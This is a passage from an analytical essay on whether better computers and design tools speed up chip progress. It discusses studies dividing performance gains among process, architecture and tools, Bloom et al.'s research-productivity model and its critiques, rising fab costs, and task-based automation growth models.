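The disputants could settle much of this by comparing similar chip projects that had different amounts of computing power but equally good engineers and the same prior knowledge. Suppose some teams received computers ten times as fast as the others had. The positions predict different results:

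| Position | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's guess | the 18-month interval shrinks by about two weeks |
| Jed's estimate | design takes about a tenth of the time, but new nodes arrive no sooner |
| Tyler's wider loop | little change if only one firm gets the computers, more if its suppliers and toolmakers get them too |
| Spending set by the market | chips arrive on the same dates, but research costs less |

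Hanson's objection does not imply a particular number. To answer it, researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several levels of computing power, because even a strong effect can fade as other work becomes the bottleneck. They would also have to record design time, process development time and cost separately. If they recorded only when the chip was finished, they could mistake a large saving in design for no effect.

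TSMC's switch to graphics processors for computing masks is fairly close to such a comparison, but it covers only one step. The calculation became roughly 50 times faster, and Nvidia says cost effectiveness or cycle time improved by 20 to 50 percent. If the whole improvement was time saved, the strength for this step is between about 0.05 and 0.2, well above Yudkowsky's guess and far below Jed's estimate for design. The figures do not show whether a new node arrived earlier.

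## Studies from 2011 on: how much came from fabrication, architecture and design tools

Faster computers help chip engineers largely by making design tools better, so it would be useful to know how much of past progress came from those tools. Several researchers have divided the growth in chip performance among its sources, but none of them gives design tools a separate share. The researchers also separate process technology from architecture in different ways and arrive at very different shares for each.

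### Old designs on new processes

Intel's product schedule suggests a simple way to separate process from architecture. Flamm explains that under this schedule, which Intel called "tick-tock" from 2007, the company moved an existing architecture to a new node and a year later introduced an improved architecture on the same node. The first step shows what the process adds, and the second shows what the architecture adds.

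In 2011 Shekhar Borkar of Intel and Andrew Chien chained together comparisons of this kind for two decades of Intel processors. For example, they compared the 486, which had a cache on the chip, with the 386, which did not, both in 1-micrometre technology. Performance had grown about 1,000-fold, and they attributed almost 100-fold of that to faster transistors, which leaves a little over tenfold for architecture. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. A 1,000-fold gain is three factors of ten, and transistor speed contributed almost two of them, so it accounts for about two thirds of the growth.

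In *CPU DB*, a 2012 study from Stanford University, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues collected data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Few old designs exist in modern technology, so they estimated how fast each one would run if a modern factory made it, and they call this estimate a rough sketch. They based it on the time that an inverter, the simplest gate, needs to switch four copies of itself. For example, suppose this delay falls from 100 to 50 picoseconds, an old processor scores 10 on a benchmark, and a new one scores 60. The old design would score 20 in the new technology, so faster gates account for a factor of 2 and everything else for a factor of 3.

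The method relies on generous assumptions about the old design. To make up for slow main memory, the researchers quadrupled the old chip's cache for every doubling of the clock rate, which keeps the share of time the chip spends waiting constant. They also ignored wire delays.

They concluded that process and architecture had contributed nearly equally to performance gains since the 386 of 1985, with architecture and software together improving performance about a hundredfold. The process share may be somewhat smaller than half, because they also say that if clock rates had risen only as fast as gate speed, processors would have been running at about 500 MHz, or about 30 times the 16 MHz of the first 386.

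Clock rate is the hardest gain to attribute. Designers lengthened the pipeline from two stages on the 386 to more than 30 on a late Pentium 4, which raised the clock rate well beyond what faster gates alone allowed. Attributing the whole rise to faster transistors therefore understates architecture's contribution, which may be one reason the two studies disagree. Hennessy avoids the problem by not dividing the clock-rate gain between transistors and architecture. In his tally of 40 years of progress, wider data paths gave a factor of 4, executing several instructions at once gave 10 to 20, and multiple cores gave 32. The clock rate rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, or about 1,300-fold, "through technology & architecture". On a logarithmic scale, the clock-rate gain is about half of the total.

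### What counts as architecture

Part of the hundredfold gain that Danowitz and colleagues found from sources other than the fabrication process came from better compilers. On one Intel design, the score for the Libquantum program rose 18-fold with no change to the hardware, because newer compilers could optimise its main loop.

The gain also depended on having more transistors, which came mostly from fabrication. After correcting for gate speed, the researchers found that performance rose with the 0.37th power of the transistor count. By that rule, 1,000 times as many transistors make a processor about 13 times faster. Architects had to work out how to use the extra transistors, but they could not have built the faster designs on the 386's process. The researchers count this gain as architecture, but counting it as process would be just as reasonable.

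### Specialised chips

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, chose the other way of counting. They studied chips built for one kind of task, and asked how much faster these had become beyond what their transistors would lead one to expect. From the datasheets of 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 graphics processors, they built a model of a chip's physical potential. It takes the node, the chip's area or transistor count, its clock rate and its power limit, and estimates how much work such a chip could do. They then divided the measured gain by the gain in potential:

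specialisation return = measured gain / gain in physical potential

A return of 1 means that designers used their transistors exactly as well as before.

| Chips | Measured gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips, speed per unit of area | 510 times | 1.7 |
| Video decoders, speed | up to 64 times | below 1 for the fastest |
| Graphics processors, frame rate in five tests with three games | 4.2 to 5.9 times | 0.95 to 1.44 |
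| Reprogrammable chips running the image-recognition network AlexNet | about 24 times | up to 6 |

The physical gain for the Bitcoin chips was 307-fold, or about 92 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest, but slightly lower performance per transistor. Only the neural network chips improved by much more than their physical gain, in a young field where researchers were still finding better algorithms.

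Designers did make one very large gain with the Bitcoin chips, when miners moved from general-purpose processors to dedicated hardware. Speed per unit of area rose about 600,000-fold from the first processor in the data to the best dedicated chip, but only about 600-fold among the dedicated chips. Most of the specialisation return came from such changes of platform, and it hardly grew after each one. A Bitcoin chip repeats a single fixed function, so little is left to optimise after a reasonable first design, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today.

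Fuchs and Wentzlaff include design tools in the specialisation return, along with algorithms, programming software and the choice of platform. Keeping this return near 1 was an achievement because the chips had become far larger and more complex, so it does not show that better tools added nothing. The researchers note that graphics processors needed new architectures and programming methods just to get the same relative gain from each new generation. The first architecture on a new node usually had a lower return than its predecessor, and the return recovered in later ones as engineers gained experience with the node.

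The transistor count and clock rate are also inputs to the model. If better tools let engineers place more transistors or find a slow signal path, the resulting gain is probably counted as part of the physical potential.

### Nvidia's account of its AI chips

Nvidia gives almost the opposite division for its AI chips. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, said that the company's graphics processors had become about 1,000 times faster in ten years at inference, which means running a trained AI model. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and the figures are the company's own. In a later talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he extended the comparison to about 5,000-fold over 12 years:

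| Source | Gain in 10 years | Share | Gain in 12 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times | 40% | 32 times | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 times | 37% | 12.5 times | 30% |
| Process technology | 2.5 times | 13% | 3 times | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 times | 10% | 2 times | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one processor | – | – | 2 times | 8% |

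The shares are again logarithmic. Nvidia's chips moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and then 4 bits. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter.

Complex instructions save energy because a processor has to fetch and decode every instruction, however much arithmetic it does. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules, while a single multiplication and addition needs only 1.5. Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions and uses 110 picojoules for the arithmetic. The overhead per instruction stays about the same, but the chip incurs it once instead of 64 times.

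Dally measured fabrication's share of the gain by performance per watt. He found a threefold improvement from 28 to 4 nm, not the sevenfold one the node names suggest, and he points out that the spacing of the metal wires had shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three. Performance per watt leaves out another benefit of new nodes, room for more transistors. A chip needs a great many transistors to hold thousands of matrix units, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count those transistors as physical potential. The two accounts also cover different tasks. Graphics was already a mature use of these chips, while Nvidia's 2012 chip was not designed for neural networks.

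People who accept Nvidia's total can still divide it differently. The Next Platform, a trade publication, attributed a factor of 4 to number formats and 100 to architecture, with the same 2.5 for process. It apparently counted only the fourfold drop from 32 to 8 bits, whereas Dally counted the energy saving, which is the square of that factor.

The total itself overstates the progress. It is based on the number of operations, and a 4-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one, so the gain is real only for models that still work with such coarse numbers. The gain from sparsity requires matrices with enough zeros. Updated slides on the website of the US National Academies give a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, a quarter of the gain in speed, so part of the speedup came from chips that use more power.

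Nvidia's figures do not show accelerating growth either. A 1,000-fold gain in ten years and a 5,000-fold gain in 12 both mean doubling about every year. That is much faster than Moore's law, but most of the sources of the gain are limited. For example, engineers can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice more. In Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own article about the 2023 talk, Dally says that each new processor now needs freshly invented ingredients, whereas engineers a generation ago could mostly rely on smaller transistors.

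### Where the tools went

Dally's slides show how such accounts leave out design tools. His group built an experimental chip that does about 96 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly ten times as many as Nvidia's H100. They designed it with MAGNet, a program that generates hardware from a configurable description. Dally attributes the efficiency to 4-bit numbers, reuse of data and similar features. This is correct, since the same circuit would be just as efficient if people had drawn it by hand. MAGNet made it possible for a research group to design the chip.

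The density and power figures also don't isolate the contribution of design tools. Danowitz and colleagues measured the area of an average transistor in units of the smallest square the factory could print. This area shrank fourfold between 1985 and 2005, then roughly doubled. They attribute the shrinkage to more layers of wiring and larger caches. Better placement programs may have helped pack the transistors, but the data don't separate their effect. The researchers also estimate that circuit and architectural changes, such as stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, had cut power to about an eighth of what a scaled-up 386 would need. Software helped engineers find those idle parts, but they count the saving under circuits and architecture.

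A small example shows why more data would not solve this. Suppose a company can use an old or a new process and old or new tools, and its best chip performs as follows:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old process | 1 | 1 |
| New process | 1.4 | 2 |

With old tools, engineers can only move the old design to the new process, where it runs 40 percent faster. New tools also let them design a larger processor that uses the extra transistors. The new tools add nothing on the old process, because the chip is already full.

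One way to divide the credit is to start with the best chip and remove one improvement at a time. Removing the new tools first lowers performance from 2 to 1.4, and then removing the new process lowers it to 1. This credits the tools with a factor of 1.43 and the process with a factor of 1.4, an almost even split. Removing the new process first lowers performance from 2 to 1, and then removing the tools changes nothing, so the process gets all the credit. Both calculations are correct, so the split depends on the order of removal.

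Danowitz and colleagues would move the old design to the new process and attribute the remaining factor of 1.43 to architecture. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would attribute most or all of the gain to the transistors. Tools are not named in either result. The shares that Moore attributed to cleverness and Pillai to design also include whatever the tools of their periods contributed.

Game theorists usually handle this problem with the Shapley value, which averages the results over all possible orders. Here it would give the tools about a quarter of the credit. But the Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit fairly, and the company can't use it to estimate how much further improvements to the tools would add.

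### Automatic design compared with hand design

Comparing chips made on the same node avoids part of the problem, because the process is then roughly constant. Around 2000, David Chinnery and Kurt Keutzer of the University of California, Berkeley, compared the fastest hand-designed processors with chips of the same generation designed mainly with automatic tools. The hand-designed chips ran about six to eight times as fast. Chinnery and Keutzer attributed the largest part of the gap to pipelining, and smaller parts to faster types of circuit, better layout and sizing of transistors, and differences in manufacturing.

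The comparison mixes the effect of the tools with other differences between the projects. Nobody designed the same chip twice, and the fast processors had larger teams, bigger budgets and customers who paid for speed. Pipelining is also mostly an architect's decision. The tools alone therefore accounted for well under a sixfold difference.

Companies that used automatic design accepted slower circuits than hand design would have produced, because they could finish a large chip with a team they could afford. Intel made the same trade when it automated the design of the 486's control logic but kept drawing the data path by hand. If better tools had closed the entire speed gap, automatically designed chips would have made a one-time gain of two and a half to three doublings, or five to six years of progress at one doubling every two years.

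### The roadmap's chip with 1993 tools

The 2011 edition of the industry's technology roadmap estimated how much new tools and methods had reduced the cost of designing a typical chip for a portable consumer device. Its model divides the amount of logic on the chip by the amount one engineer can design in a year, then multiplies by the cost of an engineer and the software. Each important new tool or method raises the engineer's output by an estimated percentage. The estimated cost was tens of millions of dollars with the tools of 2011, and several billion without the improvements made since 1993.

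This is a calculation from estimates, since nobody designed such a chip with 1993 tools. It multiplies many separate productivity gains, so errors in them multiply too. Some of the gains came from reusing finished blocks, which is as much a way of organising work as a tool. The model also assumes that a company would try to design the same chip whatever it cost.

That last assumption matters most. At the rate of ten transistors a day that Lattin reported in 1979, a person would need about 400,000 years of working days to lay out a billion transistors one by one. In his later talk, Dally said that designing an entire new graphics processor, which has many billions of transistors, takes about 3,000 person-years. Without better tools, a company would have made a smaller chip, or filled the space with memory and copies of existing blocks, rather than hire hundreds of thousands of layout designers.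 Chips would have been less capable at a similar design cost, and the billions of dollars in the model measure how impractical the 2011 chip would have been.

### Indispensable tools and weak feedback

Tools of this kind can be indispensable without making progress accelerate. Suppose the number of transistors that factories can fit on a chip grows by 41 percent a year, which doubles it every two years, and tools let a team of fixed size design 30 percent more transistors each year. If a company cannot hire more engineers, the number of transistors in its designs grows by only 30 percent a year. If better computers improve the tools enough for the team to design 41 percent more each year, its designs keep up with the factory. If the team can design 60 percent more each year, the company can finish designs sooner or with fewer people, but the number of transistors on its chips still grows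 by only 41 percent a year.

In this example, the feedback from computers through design tools is strong while the tools lag behind the factory. Once the tools catch up, the feedback no longer raises transistor counts. Past progress can therefore have depended heavily on the tools even if doubling their speed might have almost no effect. This is why studies that divide up past gains cannot measure the strength of the feedback, whatever share they give to architecture.

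The example leaves out performance, which can rise even if the transistor count does not. Horowitz (2014), one of the researchers behind *CPU DB*, argued that further gains would require hardware matched more closely to its applications, and tools that let experts in those applications design it. If he is right, better tools could directly add speed by making more specialised chips affordable. The record of such chips suggests that each field yields a large gain at first and much smaller ones later. If so, better tools would deliver those first gains sooner, but engineers would have to keep finding new fields, or new ideas like Nvidia's short number formats, for the growth rate to keep rising.

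## 1970s to 2020s: more researchers and costlier factories for each doubling

The studies that divide past gains among transistors, architecture and software leave out how much research the gains required. Chip firms did far more research in 2014 than in 1971, yet the number of transistors on a processor still doubled about every two years. According to the economic explanation, the industry needed the extra research just to maintain that rate.

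### Counting effective researchers

The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort spent on it. Research productivity stays constant if a fixed number of researchers can keep the technology growing at a fixed percentage rate.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a processor grew at a continuously compounded rate of 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. This corresponds to doubling every two years, or growing 41 percent from one year to the next. The paper measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates that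 the money could have hired. A firm that spends $100 million when the average graduate earns $50,000 counts as 2,000 "effective researchers", even if it spends half the money on laboratory equipment.

By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) gave the same 18-fold figure in the published version of the paper.

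### The research-effort model

Bloom and colleagues describe the decline with a simple model. With *S* for research effort, *A* for the level of technology reached and *a* for a constant:

growth rate of *A* = *a* × *S* × *A*^(−*b*)

The number *b* measures how quickly progress gets harder. When *A* is one percent higher, the same researchers achieve a growth rate about *b* percent lower.

For the growth rate to stay constant, *S* × *A*^(−*b*) has to stay constant. The second factor shrinks at *b* times the growth rate of *A*, so research effort has to grow at exactly that rate to make up for it:

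growth rate of *S* = *b* × growth rate of *A*

With the paper's figures, 6.8 = *b* × 35, so *b* is about 0.2. Multiplying both sides of the model by *A* gives the amount added per year, *a* × *S* × *A*^(1 − *b*). The feedback strength is the exponent, 1 − *b*, or about 0.8, which is not far below the threshold of 1.

In the model, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, growth by 2014 would have been about 1,000-fold instead of about 3 million-fold. The next doubling would have taken more than eight years.

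A more general version replaces *S* with *S*^λ. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work. With λ at 3/4, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year, which gives a *b* of 0.15 and a feedback strength of 0.85. The ratio λ/*b* is about 5 whether λ is 1 or 3/4. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains that in steady growth this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

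The answer also depends on which research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several measures, and the last two columns follow from their yearly rates:

| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Per year | *b* | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Narrow, less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
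| Broad, less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The narrow measures count each firm's research in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel this share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. The broad measure counts all the research of specialised chip firms. The Intel row is weak evidence about the industry, because in 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

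Bloom and colleagues also estimated *b* for other technologies, and chips had the lowest positive value. For comparison, *b* was 3.4 for the American economy as a whole and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Research productivity in chips still fell fast because chips improved quickly and each improvement made the next one harder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra research worthwhile.

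The size of *b* depends on the unit of progress. If a measure of chips grows half as fast as the transistor count, in percentage terms, the same research figures give a *b* twice as large. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2019) also measures the productivity of American chip factories, meaning their output relative to all the labour, capital and materials they used, and gets a *b* of about 0.3. But changing the unit in this way cannot make *b* negative, so the feedback strength stays below 1.

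### Criticisms of the measure

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) objects that the original paper's result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant percentage gain. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the number of transistors added per year grew more than a million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold.

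Both calculations are correct and consistent with each other. With a feedback strength of about 0.8, researchers add many more transistors each year than their predecessors did, but too few to keep the percentage rate constant without extra effort. Whether progress accelerates depends on the percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues wrote that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

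Guzey and colleagues also list four adjustments that together would reverse the result:

1. Counting only semiconductor research lowers the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold, as in the narrow measure.
2. If half of the remaining research concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is fourfold.
3. If the most talented engineers left for software, and the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, effort has not risen at all.
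4. If large old firms make it twice as hard to get an idea into production, effort has halved.

The second adjustment is plausible. The third is shakier, because it relies on a study of how often mathematically gifted young people later earned doctorates and patents. Bloom and colleagues argue that dividing by wages already corrects for talent, since less able researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. The fourth adjustment would change only the explanation. If firms need more people per doubling because they have become bureaucratic, this holds back acceleration just as harder engineering problems would.

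After the first two adjustments, *b* is about 0.09 and the feedback strength is about 0.91, still below 1. Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the effort needed for a doubling stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that there were no more equally able researchers working on Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975.

Intel dominates the spending data, so the trend could simply mean that Intel had become worse at research. To check this, the blog Nintil counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, which do not design processors. Their spending rose 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or about eightfold after adjusting for wages. This rise is steeper than in the baseline, but part of it reflects TSMC's growth, since the company was still small in 1995.

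Errors in the early data matter more. If Bloom and colleagues missed much of the 1970s research, they overstate the rise in research. To limit this error, they included firms that later disappeared or shrank, such as Fairchild. Research in other fields that helped chipmakers would have the opposite effect, because it makes chip researchers look more productive than they were.

*Must-Read*, a short commentary from the American research centre Equitable Growth, argues that it is odd to be surprised that each doubling takes more people, because after 25 doublings the next one adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it supports the view that steady exponential growth needs an explanation.

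### Better tools and harder problems in one number

Nintil also asks why the problems should get harder faster than the tools get better. Each step is more complex than the last, but engineers have better computers and materials to work with. Nintil has no good explanation, and the data on research effort can't provide one, because *b* combines the effects of harder problems and better tools.

Suppose that problems get harder with strength *d*, and that better computers raise researchers' output with strength *h*. The model becomes:

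growth rate of *A* = *a* × *S* × *A*^*h* × *A*^(−*d*)

The two powers of *A* merge into *A*^(*h* − *d*), so the measured *b* equals *d* − *h*. All of these cases give the observed *b* of 0.2:

| Help from computers (*h*) | Growing difficulty (*d*) | Measured *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

In the first case, computers contributed nothing, while in the last, each one percent improvement in computers made researchers one percent more productive, but the difficulty of improving chips grew faster than their productivity. Both cases give the same transistor counts and research spending, so we can't tell from these figures how much computers helped. To find out, someone would have to change the engineers' computers without changing the state of chip technology, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment.

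Bloom and colleagues measure research input by dividing chip firms' whole research budgets, including spending on computers, by wages. But each decade a dollar bought far more computing and less of an engineer's time, so dividing by wages understates the growth in computing input. Part of the computers' help is therefore counted as higher research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same problem for AI research, where no existing price index fits.

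Suppose that computers take up 10 percent of the budget, that the price of the same computing power falls by 30 percent a year, and that wages rise by 4 percent a year. Research effort, with the computing counted in full, then grows by about 10.2 percent a year instead of the baseline 6.8. That raises *b* to about 0.3, closer to the true difficulty *d*.

The record indicates that computers did help, but that over four decades the problems got harder somewhat faster than the tools improved. The margin was small enough that if *h* had been 0.3 higher at the same difficulty, growth would have accelerated even with a fixed number of researchers.

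### Rock's law and the size of a factory

Besides research, chipmakers have to pay for factories. The cost of a new chip factory has doubled about every four years. This rule of thumb, which people in the industry call Rock's law after the investor Arthur Rock, is about as rough as Moore's law.

Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. If a new factory costs twice as much as one built four years earlier but prints four times as many transistors on the same number of wafers, its cost per transistor is half as high. If density only doubles in those four years, the cost per transistor stays the same.

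Rock's law affects how many factories the market can support. A factory cost that doubles every four years grows 19 percent a year, while the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose only 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998. If equipment stayed a constant share of that processing cost, a new factory had to process about 13 percent more silicon each year to pay for itself, or twice as much every six years. Whenever demand for the most advanced chips grew more slowly than that, some firms had to drop out.

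In the early 2000s, more than 20 companies could make chips at the newest node. After GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, gave up its 7 nm node in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained at the leading edge of logic chips. With fewer firms, the industry duplicates less research, but it also makes fewer independent attempts at each problem, and equipment makers have fewer customers to pay for new equipment.

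### The missing larger wafer

The industry used to offset much of its rising costs by moving to larger wafers. A machine that handles larger wafers costs more but produces many more chips in each pass. According to Flamm, the last such move was to 300 mm wafers at the 130 nm node, around 2002. Intel's plans from 2005 showed 450 mm wafers, with 2.25 times the area of 300 mm wafers, arriving at the 22 nm node.

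Intel introduced the 22 nm node in 2012 on 300 mm wafers, and chipmakers never adopted a larger size. A new wafer size requires new versions of nearly all the machines in a factory, and the equipment makers would have had to recover their development costs from a handful of customers. Without larger wafers, Intel's processing costs kept rising. At Intel's average increase of 14 percent per node, the cost of processing a wafer nearly doubles after five nodes.

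### The end of Intel's two-year cycle

Intel's two-year cycle ended with the 14 nm node of 2014, and Flamm notes that the company acknowledged this in its annual report for 2016.

Intel's 10 nm node took about five years. Intel had planned an unusually large increase in density, 2.7-fold, and attempted it before extreme ultraviolet machines were ready for production. Its engineers had to print the finest layers with several masks each, and too many chips came out defective. Measured by density, the delay was smaller than it looks, because a 2.7-fold gain in five years amounts to doubling every three and a half years.

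TSMC took the lead, but the intervals between its process generations have grown too. It began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm in late 2022 and at 2 nm in late 2025.

TSMC's research spending rose from about $1.9 billion in 2014 to $6.4 billion in 2024. Its spending on factories and equipment rose from about $10 billion in 2014 to $41 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. These totals exaggerate how much harder each node has become, because TSMC also built more factories to meet demand for AI chips and took over work from firms that had dropped out. But they do suggest that a lack of money did not make the intervals longer.

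### Why firms may aim for a steady pace

Some of the steadiness may have been deliberate. If everyone expects a new node every two years and invests accordingly, the expectation can make itself come true, a possibility that Yudkowsky also raised. Firms had several reasons to keep to a schedule:

- A chipmaker that is ready a year before its suppliers has to wait or develop the missing equipment itself.
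- Customers plan their own products around the next node. A company that designs a chip for a process due in two years gains little if the process arrives after one, but can lose a whole season of sales if it arrives after three.
- Each node has to pay for itself before the next one replaces it. Spread over two years, the $7 billion for Intel's 32 nm node comes to $3.5 billion a year, but a new node every year would double that.

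Intel's 10 nm node shows the danger of attempting a design before suppliers have the tools for it. Like Intel, TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without extreme ultraviolet light, but it chose a less ambitious design and had them in production a year before Intel's 10 nm chips arrived in volume.

Research effort rose over this period, which is hard to explain unless the problems got harder faster than the tools improved. If targets had controlled the pace and better computers had only saved money, research effort should have fallen.

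### Targets that the industry beat or missed

In the 1990s, the industry kept reaching new nodes a year ahead of its roadmap, so the roadmap's targets evidently did not hold it back. If the targets had set the pace, the industry should have met them fairly consistently. The targets also don't explain why the interval between nodes settled at two years instead of shrinking to one.

After 2014 Intel missed its target by years, although it had strong reasons to meet it. Its research budget rose from $11.5 billion in 2014 to $13.4 billion in 2019, which is roughly constant after adjusting for wages. Under the research-effort model, constant effort should have produced a 2.7-fold gain in a little over three years, but Intel took five. The model describes the whole industry, so it is only a rough guide to one firm, but the delay suggests that Intel had run into a problem it could not solve with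 a target and its usual budget.

Flamm reports that Intel and others apparently left the shared roadmap around 2012, two years before the cycle ended. Losing the roadmap may have made delays more likely. But the firms may equally have left because so few of them remained to follow a common schedule, or because they already expected to miss it.

People also revised the target when the pace of progress changed, as Moore did in 1975, so it would have looked accurate whatever the pace. Targets therefore probably kept the pace steadier within a period, because firms were penalised for being late and gained little from being very early, but they do not explain why the pace changed between periods.

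### What much higher spending could have bought

In the research-effort model, more money speeds up progress, but the speedup fades. Suppose the industry had doubled its research effort in some year and then let it grow at the usual 7 percent a year. The annual growth rate of transistor counts would have jumped from 35 to 70 percent. But each further improvement would have been harder to make, so after ten years the growth rate would have fallen to about 46 percent. By then chips would have had 7.6 times as many transistors as they otherwise would, a lead of about six years. The lead would eventually have approached a factor of 32, or ten years.

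These figures are optimistic because they assume that doubling the number of researchers immediately doubles the rate of progress. If it raises the rate by only 41 percent (a λ of 1/2), chips after ten years have about three times as many transistors as they would have had otherwise, a lead of a little over three years. The eventual lead is still ten years, since the ratio λ/*b* has not changed, but it takes much longer to build up. Bloom and colleagues expect a sudden increase in research to involve more duplication than a gradual one.

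To grow twice as fast permanently, the industry would have had to start with twice the effort in 1971 and then increase it by about 14 percent a year. By 2014 its effort would have grown more than 300-fold instead of 18-fold. For growth to accelerate, that percentage would have had to keep rising.

The firms could not have afforded such sums. Intel already spent about a fifth of its revenue on research in 2014, so even one doubling of that budget would have taken two fifths. Faster progress would have brought in more revenue, but it would also have forced the firms to replace their factories sooner. Governments could have paid for more research, and the model is consistent with this bringing chips forward by some years. But more money would not have shortened the months that each experimental wafer spends in the factory, so the true gain would probably have been smaller than the model's estimate.

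## 2017 to 2026: growth models in which automation does not accelerate progress

The research-effort model treats research as a single input, so it cannot explain why better computers did not offset the growing difficulty of research. Economists who study automation instead divide work into tasks. In their models, growth can stay steady for decades while machines take over one task after another.

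Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described such a model in a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth. Machines do some tasks, people do the rest, and the machines' part grows over time. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The machines in this model do not improve, but the economy keeps accumulating more of them, so automated tasks become cheap and their share of total cost falls. In later versions the machines also improve, which lowers the share in the same way. Most of the cost then lies in the tasks that people still do, and those tasks limit how fast the economy grows. The model also allows explosive growth, but only if machines take over all tasks, including research.

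### Two tasks that complement each other

For two equally important tasks with outputs *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, the usual production function is:

total output = (½ × *Y*₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × *Y*₂^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so a very large *Y*₁ adds almost nothing to the sum and *Y*₂ limits the total. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/(½/*Y*₁ + ½/*Y*₂), which is Amdahl's law for a job in which tools can do half the work.

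Suppose both tasks start at 1 and only the first improves:

| Improvement in the first task | Total output, σ = 0.3 | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 | First task's share of cost, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 1.35 | 1.998 | 32 | 0.1% |
| unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | unlimited | 0% |

In a competitive market, a task's share of cost also equals the percentage rise in output from a one percent improvement in that task. At σ = 0.5, a one percent improvement in the first task raises output by 0.5 percent at the start but by only 0.001 percent after the thousandfold gain, so the feedback weakens as the task improves.

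The example keeps the same people on the second task. If the people from the first task joined them and doubled that task's output, the limit at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4 but would not disappear.

### Why growth can stay steady while automation continues

If machines only got better at a fixed set of tasks, their contribution to growth would fade away. Taking over new tasks restores it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show how the two effects combine:

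productivity growth = baseline growth + machines' share of cost × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Productivity here means output relative to all the labour and capital used. The baseline covers gains from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, such as higher-quality products. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was about −0.1 percent a year, the machines' share averaged 35 percent, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give productivity growth of about 1.2 percent a year (−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6).

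Growth accelerates in this equation only if one of its terms rises. By the paper's estimate, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. But capital's share of income was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. From 1950 to 2000, automation raised capital's share about as much as cheaper machines lowered it, so the part of the economy that benefited from fast-improving machines hardly grew.

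### Measuring past automation

Most of the data come from American government accounts, but no official series records which tasks machines had taken over. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far each was automated, decade by decade. They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with high labour costs first. The resulting lower bound on the gap between machine and human improvement ranges from 3.2 percentage points a year in agriculture to 9.5 in computers and electronics, which includes chips.

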